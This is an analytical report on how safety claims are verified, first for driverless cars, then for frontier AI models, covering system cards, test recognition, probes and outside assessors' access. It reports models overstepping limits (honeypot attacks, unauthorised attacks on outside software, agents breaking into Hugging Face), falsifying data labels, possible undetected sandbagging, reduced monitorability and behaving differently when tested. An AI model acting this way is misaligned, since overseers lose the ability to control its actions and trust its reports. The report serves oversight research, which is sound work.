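Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the 736 crashes in their final sample too minor for a reasonable person to report. A revised order took effect on June 16, 2025, and set a minimum level of damage similar to the one for police reports. This should make future comparisons easier, but counts from before and after the change measure different things. For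 driver assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road, the revision also ended the requirement to report a crash solely because a car was towed. The new form left out the postcode of the crash, which researchers need to compare neighbourhoods. Waymo says that NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Infobae's count of 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months is little evidence of how safe the cars are without the mileage and the severity of the crashes. In 41 percent of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than one mile per hour. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but every other company released very limited figures or none, so Teoh and colleagues had to leave them out of their comparison with human drivers.

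Even Waymo's mileage isn't broken down by time of day, software version, or whether the car was empty. About 41 percent of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, but this could mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night. A researcher would need miles by time of day for both groups to find out. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by location. They add that reading every crash account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

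### Tesla's comparison

Tesla has published far less. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. These figures make the cars seem about nine times safer with Autopilot on.

People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads. Someone who does 30 percent of their driving on motorways will average 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system that makes no difference to safety, but is used on motorways 90 percent of the time, will average 1.2 and look twice as safe. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found that most of a safety advantage Tesla had earlier reported for Autopilot disappeared after he adjusted for road type and driver age.

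Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or a similar restraint deployed, while the national average included milder crashes that drivers reported to the police. And a human was supervising Autopilot the whole time, so the figure can't show how safely the computer would drive alone, which is what a passenger in a driverless Tesla would want to know.

In November 2025, Tesla released a more careful comparison for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The comparison separated motorways from other roads, but Tesla did not release the individual crash records and local mileage that others would need to repeat the calculation.

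Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars to monitor them. In its federal reports on that year's crashes, it withheld the written accounts as confidential business information. Readers could learn the date of a crash and its worst injury, but not how the crash happened. The IIHS method depends on those accounts, so it can't work for a company that withholds them. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read, and recommended that NHTSA stop companies from redacting entire accounts.

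### Simulation and safety cases

Companies have long argued that road miles are only part of the evidence. When its cars had driven a million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) already cited simulations of real fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoids collisions. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software prevented every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

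This is good evidence that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. But humans had caused every crash in the study, so it could not reveal mistakes that only software makes. In 2023, for example, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise, and the car dragged her along the road. A human driver might well have realised that someone was under the car. Simulating old crashes between human drivers would not have exposed this fault.

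A company can also simulate billions of miles of ordinary driving. By the 3/n rule, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper limit on the death rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate. But this limit applies only to the simulated world, so the company also has to show that real streets resemble it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman imagines a car that trains around people in orange safety shirts and might learn to recognise the shirts instead of the people. If the simulated pedestrians wore orange shirts too, the car could pass billions of miles of tests and still fail to recognise someone in a grey coat. Formal proof is also difficult because, Koopman says, engineers don't know how to write down the requirements for such a system.

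Waymo addresses the problem of updates with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough to release. It says it assesses each new version against set criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check whether the process works. This is persuasive for injuries, since the rates have stayed low as the software has changed and the fleet has grown. The crash record is still too short to provide the same check for deaths.

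To judge the next release, an outsider would need its test results and the criteria it had to meet, as well as a description of the process. Koopman argued in the same article that companies should have to present this kind of evidence to an independent agency. He thought they could do so without publishing their algorithms, because engineers in aviation already check safety from inside the manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements.

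## Safety claims about the most capable models

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This makes a good test record harder to interpret than a driverless car's good driving record, because the car doesn't drive more carefully when researchers are counting its crashes. The difficulty is greatest for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective.

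Developers make most of these claims in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its results in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, the same day as the model. It compares Astra mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI claims about Astra

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities on its own scale. In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat, and a model rated Critical could help an expert create a new one. In cybersecurity, a model rated Critical can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

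| OpenAI's claim | Its main evidence | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability is Critical | Astra found and used two unknown flaws during a test | Irregular |
| Biological ability is High, not Critical | Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of four laboratory tests and on none of four design tests | SecureBio |
| Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages better than Sol | It resisted 99.79% of attacks, against 96.23% for Sol | Gray Swan |
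| Astra misbehaves less than Sol | It did better in simulated work, hacking exercises and coding tasks | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research |

The evidence for the cyber rating is hard to dispute, because the model found two unknown flaws. A low score on a biology test is weaker evidence, because the model may have an ability that the test failed to bring out, so OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound. OpenAI also had difficulty setting thresholds for three of the four design tests, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. SecureBio, which recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, had four business days for its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

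The evidence about misaligned behaviour, which a model's developers or users did not want, consists mostly of comparisons between two models, Sol and Astra. In one test, researchers set very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another test, when the model ran into a barrier such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

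Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the monitor might explain some of it. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these coding tasks by judging the model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information. To account for the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehaviour would have to be less than half its rate for Sol's. The honeypot result is more reliable because an attack is visible in the model's actions.

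AISI, a government body, built a different hacking exercise, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Everything outside the model was simulated. Astra had never touched the honeypot in OpenAI's test, but in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's exercise, about one in eight, it attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise without authorisation. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

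The other outside results were more favourable. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July predecessor of Opus 5.5, argues for the model's safety partly by comparing it with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. It judges that Opus 5 is no more capable overall, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

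Anthropic claims that Mythos 5, another model from 2026, behaves in a more aligned way than other developers' models. It also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Gray Swan again supplied an outside check, and Mythos 5 had the best result so far on its test of hidden malicious instructions.

Customers can't easily check Anthropic's claims about its models' dangerous abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable declines such a task, the customer learns that the safeguards worked, but not what the model could have done without them.

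*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, objects that the AI systems grading the model came largely from the same family as the model. Their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to OpenAI, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for signs that a model recognized it was being tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how realistic its simulated coding tasks were. The critique concludes that Anthropic states some of its verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

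### The same-record argument

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better behavioural tests would not solve the problem. These tests measure only what a system outputs in chosen situations. If a model with a hidden objective conceals it in every test, its results will match those of a model without one, and an auditor cannot distinguish the two by any analysis of those results.

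Seth and Sankarapu therefore separate claims by the evidence each one needs. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or measure bias or robustness within stated limits, but they can't show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive people. For those claims, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. They also count limits on catastrophic ability among the claims that behavioural tests can't verify. On this view, tests can support Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity but can't verify that it falls short of Critical in biology. The argument doesn't undermine the law firm's accuracy test, since nothing suggests that a translator would drop fewer "nots" when it was being tested.

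One objection is that regulators already accept test results and safety cases for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Nobody can yet describe such limits for the most capable AI models.

Their claim about what governments now demand is less well supported. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and concluded that many assume evidence that outside testers cannot provide. But they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, and they accept that a provider may satisfy a law with documents and its own statements. Requiring a company to assess a risk also does not necessarily mean requiring proof that the risk is absent.

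### What a clean record is worth

Behavioural tests cannot verify a claim that a model lacks some property, because a model that has the property and conceals it perfectly would produce the same test record as one that lacks it. The tests can still be useful, since a model that conceals the property imperfectly might reveal it. How strongly a clean record supports the claim depends on how likely perfect concealment is.

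Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. The auditor runs a set of tests that would expose the tendency 95 percent of the time in a model that did not conceal it, and never in a model that did. A model without the tendency always passes. Let c be the chance that a model with the tendency conceals it during tests. Such a model passes with probability

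c + (1 − c) × 0.05.

If c is 0.5, this is 0.525. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passed has the tendency anyway is

(0.1 × 0.525) / (0.1 × 0.525 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.5 percent.

| Chance of concealment (c) | Chance of the tendency after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

The tests cut the risk from 10 percent to less than 1 percent if there is no concealment, but leave it at 10 percent if concealment is certain, the case Seth and Sankarapu describe.

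More tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk. With c at 0.5, it falls only from 5.5 to 5.3 percent, even if the tests expose every unsafe model that isn't concealing anything. Waymo can lower the upper bound on its death rate by driving more miles without a death, but an auditor who wants to get below 5.3 percent needs evidence about concealment, which more passed tests don't provide.

A failed test doesn't depend on c at all. Sol's attacks on the honeypot refuted any claim that it would leave such targets alone.

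### How often models recognise tests

A model that behaves well only during tests has to recognise them. Researchers measure this by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. When Apollo examined Astra, it did so in 41.1 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 percent at the very high setting. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the rate was 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol. In the original employee traffic, which came from several models, it was 0.76 percent.

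Anthropic reports that written recognition of being tested is significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. It also reports significant rates of such recognition in Mythos 5, and says that the model does not always put it into words. Counts of test recognition based on written reasoning are therefore probably too low.

None of these rates is a value for c, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. OpenAI tried to separate recognition from its effect on behaviour by excluding every coding task in which either model had mentioned a test. In the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer in the full set. If Astra had behaved well mainly when it wrote about being in a test, the gap should have shrunk. The comparison can't rule out that Astra behaved differently when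 it recognised a test without mentioning it.

A model can also look worse than it is because it recognizes that it is being tested. In AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI has begun further experiments on how much believing that a system is simulated affects what models do.

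Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour in its results are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because the rates of recognition were high and Apollo had three days for testing.

### Less informative reasoning

Written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about why a model did something. For example, the reasoning can help show whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a deliberate failure. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with Sol's.

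OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. The second model did worse than it had with Sol, mostly because Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning. With longer reasoning, most of the difference disappeared. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, although part of that gain came from quirks of the tests.

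Astra may also need to write out less of its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI warns that its estimate for Astra could be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

OpenAI concludes that its monitors would probably not reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. This conclusion comes mostly from experiments in which researchers told Astra to underperform, so it concerns the model's ability to do this rather than its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI remains confident in the release because Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its alignment tests, but those tests are also behavioural.

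### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. They first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, including things the researchers had never rewarded.

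Four teams who knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model then investigated it.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts and answers only | 1 | 0 |

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, but the game's design can't establish that much. The losing team lacked access to both the model's parameters and its training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data included documents that described the flaws, and a team could learn a lot by finding and reading them. A real hidden objective might develop without any such documents.

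The game was also small. Even if the three successes were independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37 percent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The teams also had good reason to expect that there was something to find. If an auditor searches a commercial model and finds nothing, one game with one model gives little basis for deciding whether there was nothing to find or the search failed.

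### Evidence from inside the model

A linear probe is a simple way to look for a property in a model's internal activations. Researchers collect activations from responses they know to be honest or deceptive and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They can then apply it to new responses. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic cases of concealment. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest responses, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive ones.

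Probes could reduce the problem in the Bayesian example because they do not rely on what the model writes. With c at 0.5, a probe that exposed half of the concealing models and never flagged a model without the tendency would lower the remaining risk from 5.5 percent to about 3 percent.

But the probes also flag honest responses, and as with the tests for substituted models, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

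It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception in general. Researchers can train and test a probe only on examples where they already know whether the model was being deceptive, and a kind of deception that nobody has labelled may look different inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu add that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe even if the signal being measured has little to do with the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious method that tries to split a model's activations into features people can understand, have done worse than linear probes in some studies and no better than random baselines in others. No efficient inspection could find the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

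So far, evidence from models' internals has been better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. When Mythos 5 took reckless actions, for instance, Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model represented those actions as breaking the rules. An analysis that found no such signal would be harder to interpret.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that combines three kinds of internal evidence:

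- A probe for the property has to reach an AUC of at least 0.95 on examples that the developer has not seen.
- Disabling the parts of the model thought to produce the behaviour has to change the behaviour by a set amount.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent auditor would repeat all three inside secure hardware and publish the result even if it was negative. Agreement between the three would be more convincing than any one of them. But the trial covers only claims that an auditor can score on a set of test cases. The proposal's example is that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, which an auditor can already test by asking. The trial would leave out the claims that behavioural tests handle worst, such as "The model has no hidden objective". Seth and Sankarapu think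 the probes are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is still out of reach above about 400 billion. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

### How far results carry over to real use

AISI, which tests these models, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". It says they are a significantly harder scientific problem than tests of ability, because testers have to determine what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave.

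Several evaluators made similar points to NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford said evaluations are less accurate for systems of several interacting agents than for single models, where fewer things can affect the outcome. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, still considers test results among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models.

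Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they are not doing it for the sake of some very long-term goal. This judgement is reasonable if he believes that current models would struggle to conceal such a goal across everything researchers have observed, which amounts to a low value of c. He would need to revise it if models became better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that this is already happening, and that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

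## Access for outside assessors at AI companies

If users can't check a provider's claims, someone with better access may be able to check for them, as accountants examine a company's books for investors who never see them. The value of an outside assessment depends on what the company lets the assessors see, how long they have, what they may publish and who pays them. In 2026, OpenAI and a few small research groups had to settle these terms with almost no rules to guide them.

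### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents should have been isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work.

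The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in August. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and focused on the week from July 7 to July 13. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them only two days and later invited them back twice.

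Using OpenAI's records, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. A customer could have learned none of this by using OpenAI's products. The conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning can be incomplete.

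Three people reading 70,000 messages in six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds per message. Wijk and colleagues therefore had other AI agents do much of the analysis, but warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work often missed key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He added that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI systems are trying to do when many of them work together.

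METR's report opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This helps readers, who can't see what a company has cut. But investigators can give this assurance only about material they saw, not about records they were never shown. They also focused mainly on one week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The evidence in METR's report isn't enough to confirm or refute that number.

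### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that evaluators there would have "employee-like access".

Neither promise specified exactly what an evaluator would see, and several groups tried to fill in the details. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, recommended that assessors work continuously, report in detail at least quarterly, and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. They would examine how well a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. In October, METR proposed that assessors should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as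 an employee studying similar questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had no influence on a company's decisions.

On September 22, OpenAI published its own account of what it wants from outside assessors. It listed four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a company broke its own rules, since a later fix can't undo that.

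In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

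Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may also break a rule about confidential information. An outsider can't judge between them without knowing what the three employees shared, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

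### The agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One agreement concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Duration and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Six people for four months, two public reports |
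| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records for that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks, with no public results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
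| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can remove confidential information before the assessors publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from Apollo's terms, the most detailed made public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

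OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

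By the standard Altman set, Korbak seems right, since an ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without checking a list first. The restriction also has less effect on an assessor testing a stated claim, who can ask for the relevant records, than on one who doesn't yet know what is wrong. That assessor depends on people mentioning the problem, and a list drawn up by the company may leave those people out.

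The agreements are still a large improvement on the three days Apollo had to test the finished GPT-6 Astra. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. These are claims that something did not happen, which no number of behavioural tests can verify, so records of training and internal use are valuable evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists some of what Apollo will see, including code, datasets, and the results of training runs, with the models' reasoning and rewards where available.

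METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, but its assignment is narrower. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. thezvi welcomes all four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. A customer like the law firm would have a similar complaint. An assessor with access to the right training data could search it for the random code that the firm planted in its contracts, but no one has asked these four assessors to check promises to customers.

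The disagreement had not ended by December. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale said that limited access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Without this right, Apollo could have reported finding no problem without readers learning that it had too little access to find one.

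Anthropic announced in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It was also discussing trials of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

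### Levels of access and assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 would make such arrangements easier to compare. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three access levels in one of them, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
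| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

They match these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They read "best practice" as AL1, the weakest level, which would let a company truthfully claim to follow best practice while allowing evaluators to do little more than send prompts.

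Apollo's pilot doesn't fit neatly into any level. It allows checkpoint queries, which are black-box access, but it also provides training code and data, which go well beyond minimal information. Charnock and colleagues recognise that model access, information and time can vary separately, so a company's reporting would be clearer if it covered all three. Their levels were also designed for testing dangerous abilities, not for investigating what happened inside a company.

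*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. These grade an audit's conclusions, rather than the auditor's access, by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company.
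- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. So even an AAL-2 audit could not rule out that a company had deceived the auditors in some important way.

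Even assessors with extensive access to a model may be unable to verify a company's claims. An assessor might have all of a model's parameters but only the company's word that customers use the same model. Attestation by secure hardware could help with this problem, but auditors would need records and interviews to find out whether managers had ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole organisations, including internal use of models, information security and how companies make safety decisions.

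The proposal may be biased, because some of its authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit if companies had to hire more auditors. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and these authors are also among the people with the most experience of auditing.

### Obstacles during a test

Even an assessor with the right kind of access may not get enough of it. Companies often limit how many requests a tester can send in a given time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. In Apollo's test of Astra, for example, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If a rate limit had allowed only 500 runs, Apollo would have had about a 43 percent chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983⁵⁰⁰). By the 3/n rule, 500 clean runs would only have shown that the falsification rate was probably below 0.6 percent, which is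 more than three times the rate Apollo measured.

Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities, as they do for customers of Claude Fable 5.1. Testers therefore ask for versions without the usual refusals, which are the versions companies are most reluctant to share.

The model may also change during or after a test. Companies keep training a model while outsiders test it, and replace old versions soon after release. If a company swaps the checkpoint halfway through a test that finds 10 failures in 1,000 runs, all 10 might have come from the earlier version. That version would then have failed in 2 percent of its runs, and the later one would not have failed at all. The tester needs to know when the swap happened. Other researchers also need continued access to the old version to repeat the test.

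Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their models and the software around them. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Assessors would combine occasional thorough reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after serious incidents.

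Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. With more time, an assessor can design tests for a particular model, fix mistakes and repeat surprising results. This reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, so the company benefits too.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outside assessors access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone who knows how a safety filter works can look for ways around it. A model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally share one company's methods with another.

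Outside tests can also cause accidents. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at Irregular, the firm that checked Astra's cyber rating, led to incidents involving AI systems from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to isolate tests and when to stop them. These incidents are a good reason to supervise dangerous experiments closely, but not to withhold old records. Records can leak, but sharing them doesn't risk setting off an attack on someone's servers.

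Privacy is another reason. To check how a model behaves in real use, an assessor may have to read what employees or customers sent it. The law firm might want someone to verify its provider's promises but would not want that person to read its clients' contracts.

Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use:

- Assessors read sensitive documents in a secure room on site, with temporary accounts that expire automatically.
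- Each assessor sees only what their part of the work requires, and the company keeps a log of what they open.
- Software lets them run some tests on a model's internals without being able to copy its parameters.
- Contracts forbid them to share what they learn.

Such measures take staff time to set up, and a company may have few people with the right experience. A standard procedure would help because the company and its assessors wouldn't have to renegotiate everything for each model. The measures also work better against leaks than against bias. When a company limits assessors to what their work requires, someone has to decide what that is, and at OpenAI the company has a large say in the decision.

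Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for an auditor to read. This is less attractive after METR's experience in August, when its investigators found that AI agents made serious mistakes in their analysis. The investigators could go back to the original records, but an auditor who saw only the summary could not find such mistakes. The method might work for simple questions whose answers someone can check by sampling, such as how many times a monitor raised an alarm.

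### What the law requires

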